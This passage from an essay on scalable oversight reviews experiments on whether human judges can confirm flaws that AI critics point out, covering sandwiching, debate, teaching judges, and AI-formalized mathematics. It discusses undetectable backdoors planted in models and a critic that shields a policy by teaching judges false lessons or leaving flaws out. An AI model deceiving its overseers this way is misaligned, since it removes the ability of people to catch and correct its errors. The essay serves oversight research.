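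McAleese and colleagues came close to this design with competition programming problems. They paired a program that passed the problem's test suite with one that failed it, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The model had written both programs, so the errors were natural, but the labels came from the tests rather than a person. The critics did not significantly help the contractors pick the correct program.

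The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but had put much less computing power into the critiques, and the critics could not spot the bugs. The judges therefore had no identified flaw to confirm, so this negative result is not evidence of the ceiling. A stronger critic might have supplied an input on which the program fails. A judge allowed to run the code could then have confirmed the bug in seconds, while other judges would have had to trace the program by hand.

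Formal mathematics is a similar source of known flaws. Proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. An experimenter can take a proof that the checker accepts and change one step so that it no longer follows. If the checker rejects the changed proof, that proof is broken, but the theorem isn't necessarily false, since someone might repair the step.

Altering the theorem itself can make it false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. If the experimenter changes 39 to 40, the statement is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge given this counterexample needs only arithmetic to confirm the flaw. In advanced mathematics, the counterexample may be an object that the judge doesn't understand, and showing that it is a counterexample may take another long proof. Without the checker, the judge might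 then be unable to confirm the flaw.

Cryptography can make planted flaws extremely hard to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can hide a backdoor in the model and keep a secret key. Anyone with the key can get a rejected application approved by changing it slightly. In one of their constructions, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot efficiently find an input where it behaves differently from the same model without the backdoor.

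A critic that has the key can give it to the judge, who can alter a few applications and watch the decisions change. The judge can then easily confirm a flaw that is nearly impossible to find. A critic without the key may have good reason to believe that the company planted a backdoor, and may be right, but the judge can't confirm the claim by querying the model. The same claim about a clean model would look just as plausible under every such test, so the symmetry between true and invented claims here follows from a theorem.

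| Flaw | How the experimenter knows | What would let a judge confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in a sum | Arithmetic | The position of the digit |
| Program that fails a test | The test suite | The failing input and permission to run the program |
| Power grid with no working setting | A search of every setting | The computer search, but not the claim alone |
| False version of a theorem | A proof checker | A simple counterexample, or a checker that the judge trusts |
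| Hidden backdoor | Having planted it | The key |

None of the experiments described here gave judges both true and false claims about flaws like those in the last three rows while withholding the evidence needed to tell which were true. Such an experiment would show how people respond to claims they can't confirm, and whether a critic trained on their verdicts learns to invent flaws.

It would still model the ceiling imperfectly, because in each case someone has decisive evidence that the judge could have used. For a flaw such as a drug's slow damage to the liver, there may be no key or counterexample that anyone could give the judge.

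## Experiments on judges' time, tools and expertise

Experiments with planted flaws test whether judges notice errors that somebody already understands. To study flaws closer to the ceiling, researchers can give judges less time, fewer tools or a subject they know little about, and see which flaws the judges can no longer confirm.

### Grades of confirmability

Flaws differ in what a judge needs to confirm them after a critic has pointed them out. Roughly from easiest to hardest:

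1. **A glance.** A summary gives the wrong year for an event, and the critic quotes the sentence that has the right one.
2. **An hour's work or more.** A research report draws a conclusion that the papers behind it don't support, and the judge has to read them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, note that verifying one claim in an AI-written research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.
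3. **Running code or searching sources.** An answer cites an article that doesn't exist, and a library search settles the matter. Judges may still not bother. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the experts who tested a question-answering system left its citations unchecked, perhaps because time was short and they didn't know that models invent references.
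4. **A specialist.** OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived.
5. **A community, over years.** No single doctor could confirm that a drug damages the liver after twenty years, but many hospitals that pooled their records might.
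6. **No human.** The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that the best players can't reliably recognise as good. A critic might correctly call one of them a mistake for reasons that no player could follow.

Nobody can give a confirmed example of the last grade, because confirming the flaw would move it to another grade. Even the Go example is uncertain, since strong programs could play the position out thousands of times and count the wins, a kind of test that most fields lack.

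A flaw has no fixed grade, because more training or better tools for the judge can move it to an easier one.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposes an experimental method that uses this dependence on the judge. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgments the more capable group would make.

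The experts must not take part until the end. In one example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Once these non-experts are satisfied with their method, clinicians grade the advice. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that the clinicians can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

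The method assumes that a layperson facing an expert-level model is in much the same position as an expert facing a superhuman one.

Cotra defends this assumption by appealing to continuity. If the same tools help people at several levels of ability in several fields, and no expert knowledge has leaked into the tools, there is no particular reason to expect them to fail when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This argument is plausible for small steps, but it gives less reason to expect the tools to work with a model far more capable than any human.

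One reason for doubt is that expert knowledge is already in a form that people can learn. Over generations, teachers have developed words, diagrams and exercises to explain it, and models are trained on the results. A critic that explains a point of contract law to a layperson can draw on many textbooks, but there are no textbooks on something that only the model has discovered.

Sandwiching also needs experts who agree on the answer, because otherwise nobody can grade the non-experts. A commenter on Cotra's essay observed that people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice but disagree about what it would mean for an AI to do good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds the same difficulty inside alignment research. Experts are likely to differ, for example, on how much a given experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming.

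In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Experts know how arguments in their field tend to go wrong, while a layperson recruited for an afternoon doesn't. A company that supervises an important system could also hire a team of experts for months. So when laypeople fail in half an hour, that is weak evidence that experts would fail. Their successes are encouraging mainly for models that are not too far ahead of the judges.

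### An early success

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of the experiment at Anthropic. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

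| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but the experiment was small. Each of the two tasks had five participants, and the researchers dropped the best one from each because those two had beaten the model unaided. The experiment was also lenient, because the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a superhuman model. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On MMLU, the weighted vote gave the group's most confident answers 99% confidence, but only 81% of them were right.

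### What people knew that the model didn't

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to see how the participants had succeeded. Bowman and colleagues had credited tactics such as cross-examining the model. But on MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants hadn't talked to the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

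Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simple strategy explains part of the gain: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The correlation doesn't prove this, because people also talk for longer about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy would be enough. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they trust the model on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57% of those, as it was when asked directly, the pair scores

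43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 75%,

which is what the participants scored.

This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to what people know. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, deferring improves on the model alone by k × (1 − m). With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points when m is 57%, but only about 2 points when m is 95%. People get this gain without confirming or refuting anything the model says, and it disappears once the model knows everything they know.

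The strategy can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy. Participants reported asking the model for a quotation that supported its answer, or searching the story for an unusual word it had mentioned. That is better evidence of real supervision. With the model's help, they could check a claim almost at a glance instead of spending half an hour on it, but only because they had the full text.

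### Two experiments on confirmation bias

The extended version of the same paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments designed to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time. They told participants only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

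In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions, spending about seven minutes on each. They gave a first guess and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, so the arguments gave no significant benefit overall. In an unplanned analysis, they did help when the model's answer was wrong, which is when supervision matters.

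People got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 the model had argued for the right answer this time. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. A model with consistent false beliefs, or one that was good at deceiving people, would give people fewer contradictions to notice.

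Study 2 gave judges more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without help from other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Group | Final accuracy |
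|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| The same, with suggested questions | 73% |
| Web research without any AI (10 people) | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. If the research had been informative and participants had weighed it well, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average. Confidence rose in the same way among the second batch of participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer.

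Judging by their notes, this may be because many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took that as support for its answer. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The suggested questions didn't help much either. Experts who reviewed the questions suggested for wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

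Scores varied far more among the ten people who worked without AI than among the others. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer lowered the others' scores, but the two best scores show that some non-experts could get most of these questions right with 20 minutes of searching.

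Neither study gave participants a critic that named a specific flaw, so they had to find the error as well as confirm it. We therefore can't tell from the results how many of the errors participants would have been unable to confirm even if a critic had pointed them out. The studies do show that extra time can make a judge more confident without making the judge more accurate. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results concern simple methods and lay judges, and are only weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

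### Newer models and different judges

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a weaker judge does better when a second model argues against the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, using arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. People who read a short debate between two copies of the model improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single copy arguing for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

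A debate helped, but people's accuracy was still not far above the 50% they would have got by guessing. Accuracy improved more when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people and gave confident answers more weight, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges responded differently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges started well above the human participants and so had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain why some got worse. Many oversight experiments use a weaker model in place of a person because it is cheaper, and these results are a reason to distrust that substitution.

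How a judge treats a critic's claims also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic helped in three of five pairings, cutting the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections and did much less checking of its own than it did without a critic.

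Specialists can do much better when someone gives them a particular dispute to settle. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to label claims in AI-written reports on topics in their own fields. The reports included hidden test claims whose correct labels the experimenters knew, and about four-fifths of these contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors.

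The researchers then had AI agents challenge the labels. An agent that disagreed with the current label had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. With the right evidence, specialists could confirm many errors that had escaped a first reading. However, the experimenters understood all of these errors, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of the ceiling.

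Trained readers can also reject false claims. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of its authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed 29 errors that an AI checker had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three, in which the checker had objected that the proof omitted a case the statement did not require. As one would expect of judges working well within their competence, they distinguished true claims from invented ones instead of treating both alike.

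*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) varied only the tools people used to check AI-generated answers against a document. Some had the full text, some had a search tool that retrieved the most relevant passages, and some had an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the search tool worked faster than those with the full text and made judgments of similar quality. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes, especially with long answers.

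### Oversight as a price

The judges in these experiments are usually limited by a lack of time, evidence or training. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that this is the more important case in practice. He thinks the central use of scalable oversight is to supervise actions that people could understand if they investigated for long enough, but that are too numerous to investigate so thoroughly. People often describe it instead as a way to supervise actions too subtle for any human to understand.

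Suppose a coding agent submits thousands of changes to a program. Given a month, an engineer could probably determine whether any one of them creates a security hole, but the company can spare perhaps ten minutes for each. When human effort is limited in this way, a good oversight method gives better judgments for the same effort, or equally good judgments for less.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 370 flags were right. If checking a flag takes an hour, the judge needs 370 hours to confirm the 100 real flaws. If it takes fifty hours, the judge needs 18,500 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. A critic that made no false claims would cut this to 5,000 hours. One that supplied clearer evidence could cut it much further by making each check faster.

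*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also assumes that expert time is scarce, and studies how an AI system can filter candidate solutions before experts see them without discarding the few good ones. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) observes that the hard parts of a human-written proof usually show "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Experts may lose this time-saving cue, since a reader of a uniformly smooth proof doesn't know where to look first.

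Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, because a check that would cost more than the whole project won't be done even if people could complete it in principle. But he expects much of the risk to come from early models that aren't far beyond human ability. It seems implausible to him that such a model could take a dangerous action that nobody would understand even if the project spent its whole budget investigating it, though quite plausible that it could take one that nobody would understand with a realistic budget for each action.

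Little research addresses how to meet the demands of human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known literature on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

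### Where a price and a wall differ

If the ceiling exists mainly because judges have too little time for each output, rare but thorough audits should work. Suppose a company spends six minutes on each of 10,000 outputs, or 1,000 hours in all. With another 1,000 hours, it could pick 20 outputs at random and spend fifty hours on each. If 5% of the outputs contain a flaw that takes fifty hours to find and confirm, the audit should find about one. With a large enough penalty for each flaw found, the policy would get a higher expected reward by avoiding such flaws in all its outputs. Shlegeris similarly suggests that developers may come to train large models on far fewer judgments and spend much more on each.

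If judges cannot confirm the flaws no matter how much time they have, the audit will find nothing. Thorough audits could then do harm by creating unwarranted confidence, as the research in Study 2 did.

Delay matters on either view, because an audit that takes a month can improve training but can't stop an agent from running a dangerous command today. A flaw may therefore be practical to confirm for one purpose but not for another.

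The two views also predict different results when judges get more time. Researchers could give non-experts a mixture of true and false flaw claims, with the critic's evidence, and let them work for ten minutes, a day or a month. If more time can overcome the limit, they should accept more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones the longer they work. If it can't, their verdicts should stop improving while true claims remain unconfirmed. A sandwiching experiment could detect that plateau because the experts would know which claims were true, whereas in ordinary use it would look the same as a shortage of real flaws.

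None of the experiments described here varied time over such a range. The closest evidence suggests that allowing more time may not help much on its own, because few participants in the second batch of Study 2 researched for longer than 20 minutes, although they could.

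## Whether a critique can teach the judge enough to confirm a deep flaw

If a critic can teach a judge the missing concepts and then point to the flaw, the ceiling rises as the judge learns.

Suppose the file server checks that a requested file is inside /safedir and then opens it. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a symlink to a secret file. A judge who has never heard of this kind of timing flaw must rely on the critic's claim that the attack works. But the critic can explain the general principle that checking something and using it later is unsafe if someone can change it in between. The judge can then find the check and the use in the code and see the gap between them without reproducing the attack.

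### Teaching and persuading

An explanation can also make a judge more confident but no better at judging, as happened to many of the people who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues. One way to test whether the judge has learned to recognize the flaw is to take the critic away and give the judge new programs, some with the flaw and others that look similar but are sound. A sound program might be a server that opens the file first and then checks the file it has already opened, so a later swap has no effect.

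Suppose that before the lesson the judge calls half of the flawed programs and half of the sound ones flawed. After it, a judge who has only become worried about timing might call 90% of both kinds flawed, while a judge who has understood the idea might call 90% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones flawed. If the test included only flawed programs, both judges would score 90%.

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a similar standard in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, Michie called a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it could pass on what it had learned in a form that people could use. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express this as a difference between two groups. One group studies examples alone, the other studies the machine's explanation, and both then answer new questions without help:

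effect of teaching = average score of the taught group − average score of the self-taught group

The self-taught group is necessary because people also improve with practice.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a similar test for concepts that only a machine has. A person predicts whether the concept applies to new examples, and researchers compare the predictions with the machine's answers. This shows whether the person has learned the concept, but not whether the concept is any good, because a critic could perfectly teach a mistaken idea of which drugs are dangerous.

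### Explanations that raise confidence

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people attempted visual puzzles with a missing panel, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

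Explanations worked much better on verbal logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its written reasoning corrected 47.5%. They also agreed with it more often when it was right. The reasoning may have helped because people could check it against the text of the question, but the LSAT explanations also came from a newer model. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they had become better at answering such questions without the AI.

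*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing each human–AI team with whichever of the two did better alone. In studies that gave people explanations but never told them the right answers, the teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and right answers, they did better by 0.30, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the studies varied this feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback is what makes explanations useful, explanations are less likely to help a judge at the ceiling, who never learns the right answers.

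### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied which parts of an AI's output help people check facts. The Google DeepMind researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chat model. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters.

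The fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Ten groups of about 72 raters then judged the difficult sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only one form of assistance significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict. The table shows how accuracy depended on whether the fact-checker's verdict was right.

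| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | About the same as unaided | About the same as unaided |

The table's unaided figures don't quite match the overall 69.3%, but the pattern is clear. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an accurate quotation is useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote of raters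 who saw the quotations.

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice probably explains the rise, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. The researchers suggest building assistants that teach raters, but they did not test one.

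These results support giving judges evidence they can examine themselves. But a quotation can settle whether a sentence is accurate only because the judge already understands both. For a deeper flaw, the judge may need to learn a concept before they can understand the evidence.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

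Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to teach a weaker version of AlphaZero and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The teaching requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

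The experiment had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The grandmasters studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Nobody named or described the concepts.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four improved. Three of them solved 0, 4 and 3 of 12 puzzles at first, then 5, 7 and 5 of 12. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles at first and 47% afterward. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

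In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the four new ones.

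In chess, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, regardless of how convincing the lesson was. AlphaZero's record of wins is a good reason to trust its moves, but a judge learning about drug safety or long-term plans has no comparable record to rely on.

The study had only four participants and no group that practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the last phase grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. A judge could similarly understand a critic's point and still give the wrong verdict.

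There is some evidence that people other than grandmasters can also learn from AI. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people learned strategies a machine had discovered and applied them to new versions of the task.

### Lessons in words

The grandmasters learned from examples, but a critic would usually have to explain its reasoning in words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models on explaining why a chess program rates one move above another. The models' explanations often relied on surface features of the position instead of ideas that would help in new positions.

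Ai and colleagues tested written lessons on a fault-finding task. Participants had to choose the first test for locating a fault in an electrical circuit. The best choice splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half of them. After the lesson, participants tried new circuits and two related problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

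Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 read explanations written by AI models and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the AI models' explanations did not.

AI judges had rated the AI's style of explanation above older, hand-written templates that had taught people in earlier studies. So the AI judges' ratings were poor predictors of whether people would learn from an explanation. The explanations came from models released in early 2025, and newer models may teach better.

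### Learning from AI proofs

In mathematics, someone learning from an AI can often confirm the result with a proof checker. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) describes how mathematicians learned successfully from an AI that disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They studied the proof, found it valid and then improved it significantly.

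Other proofs have been harder to learn from. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the first paper about an AI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, relied on machines to decipher the argument. Its authors expressly did not claim to have verified the proof themselves. The essay also reports that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Scott Armstrong think human understanding will still come, but after the proof instead of before it. Armstrong expected this to take some weeks.

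The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read it all, though the organisations behind Lean and its library certified it within a day. He quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof came without a paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. People can therefore be sure of a result without learning anything from its proof. Where no such checker exists, the judge has to understand the argument before being sure of the result.

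### Knowledge that comes from experience

Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts may trust a concept because of experience they can't turn into a short argument for a layperson. An AI's concepts could be even further from a judge's than an expert's are from a layperson's. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared AI proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with human ones. The earlier results cited by different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those cited in the human proofs. AI and human proofs were also more likely to diverge on more complex propositions.

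A judge can test a concept by how well it predicts known results, without following an argument for it. Suppose a critic says that a certain chemical feature predicts slow liver damage. The judge can look for that feature in 200 older drugs with known long-term effects, 20 of them harmful. If 18 of the harmful drugs and 9 of the safe ones have it, then 67% of the drugs with the feature are harmful, compared with 10% of all 200 drugs.

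This works only if the critic did not fit its rule to those same drugs, so the judge needs records the critic has never seen. The new drug may also differ from all the old ones in a way that matters. Still, the judge would have some evidence today for a claim that nobody could otherwise check for twenty years.

### When the teacher is under suspicion

The critic chooses what to teach, and it may be a copy of the policy. If it has any incentive to protect the policy's output, it could falsely teach the judge that checking a file's location twice makes a server safe. An attacker can still swap the file after the second check. A judge who believed the lesson would confidently reject true claims of a flaw, and so would do worse than a judge who was taught nothing.

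A critic can also mislead by omission. It could accurately teach three kinds of timing flaw and leave out a fourth that the policy's code contains. The judge would do well on a test of those three and might then stop looking for others.

Lessons can be wrong without any bad intent. Ai and colleagues found that some of the explanations their AI judges had scored highly ignored the structure of the circuit, which was a critical error. Experts removed these explanations before the trial, but nobody can screen explanations of a concept that no human expert understands.

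The main protection is to have someone other than the critic set the test. If the answers come from running code, a proof checker or medical records, a judge who has learned a false rule will get some of them wrong. Developers could also reward the critic for how well judges do on such tests rather than how often they accept its claims. This would favour honest teaching on subjects where such answers are available, but it gives no assurance about other subjects.

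It also helps to have the critic teach the general idea before it sees the output in dispute, because then it can't tailor the lesson to that output. Other models, including the policy, can look for mistakes in the lesson, and human specialists can review any part that is already in textbooks. These measures don't reliably reveal what the critic has left out, though a teacher from another developer is less likely to leave out the same things.

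### Teaching once and checking many times

Suppose a 200-hour lesson lets a judge settle each claim of a certain kind in one hour. Confirming a single flaw would then take 201 hours, which few projects could spare. If the judge checks 400 such claims, the average, including the lesson, falls to an hour and a half each. Companies already spend time training staff because the staff will use the training many times.

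Teaching the judge works only when many flaws depend on the same idea. Timing flaws do, but to confirm a mistake in a new kind of drug or an unfamiliar strategy, the judge may need a lesson they never use again.

Once judges can confirm timing flaws, training discourages the policy from producing them, and a growing share of the remaining flaws are kinds that nobody has taught the judges to recognise. Teaching judges to recognise each new kind raises the ceiling, but they would have to keep learning for as long as the policy kept producing new kinds of flaws.

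## Flaw claims in mathematics, software and security practice

Mathematicians and software maintainers already receive more AI output than they can read closely, including many claims that something is wrong. To settle such a claim, they usually look for a check whose result doesn't depend on the critic's competence or honesty, rather than trying to learn everything the AI knows. Easy checks of this kind exist in some fields but are almost absent in others.

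### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof for the proof checker Lean. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

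This work exposed errors in the published articles, mostly minor ones such as misprints, mistakes in tables and hypotheses missing from the statement of a result. A reader can confirm a misprint at a glance, and a specialist can recompute a table entry. Finding one case where a result fails without a hypothesis confirms that the hypothesis is missing.

Another 34 departures from the published record needed more attention. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to prove that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, but that its 1986 proof depends on an assertion that has counterexamples.

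Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) names PSL₂(49) as one group for which an assumption in John Walter's 1986 proof fails. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups in a particular family always gives another group in that family. For PSL₂(49), the operation gives a group that the family explicitly excludes, because 49 is the square of 7, and 7 is a Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of two).

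The counterexample was essential. When an agent can't get Lean to accept a step, the step may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the agent to prove. A counterexample rules out the second explanation. Group theorists can work through a single case without knowing how the agents found it, but most other people would have to trust the group theorists or a proof checker.

Axiom then consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. According to Huxiu, the mathematicians devised a new route based on a theory Solomon had published in 1976, and the AI system proved a new theorem that closed the gap.

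The error in Walter's proof was hard to find and stayed in the literature for forty years, but specialists could confirm it fairly easily once they had the counterexample, so it was below the experts' ceiling. The formalization project was also unlikely to reveal any flaw above that ceiling, because formalization exposes steps that don't follow but can't show, for example, whether a theorem is worth proving.

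### What Lean settles and what it leaves to people

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

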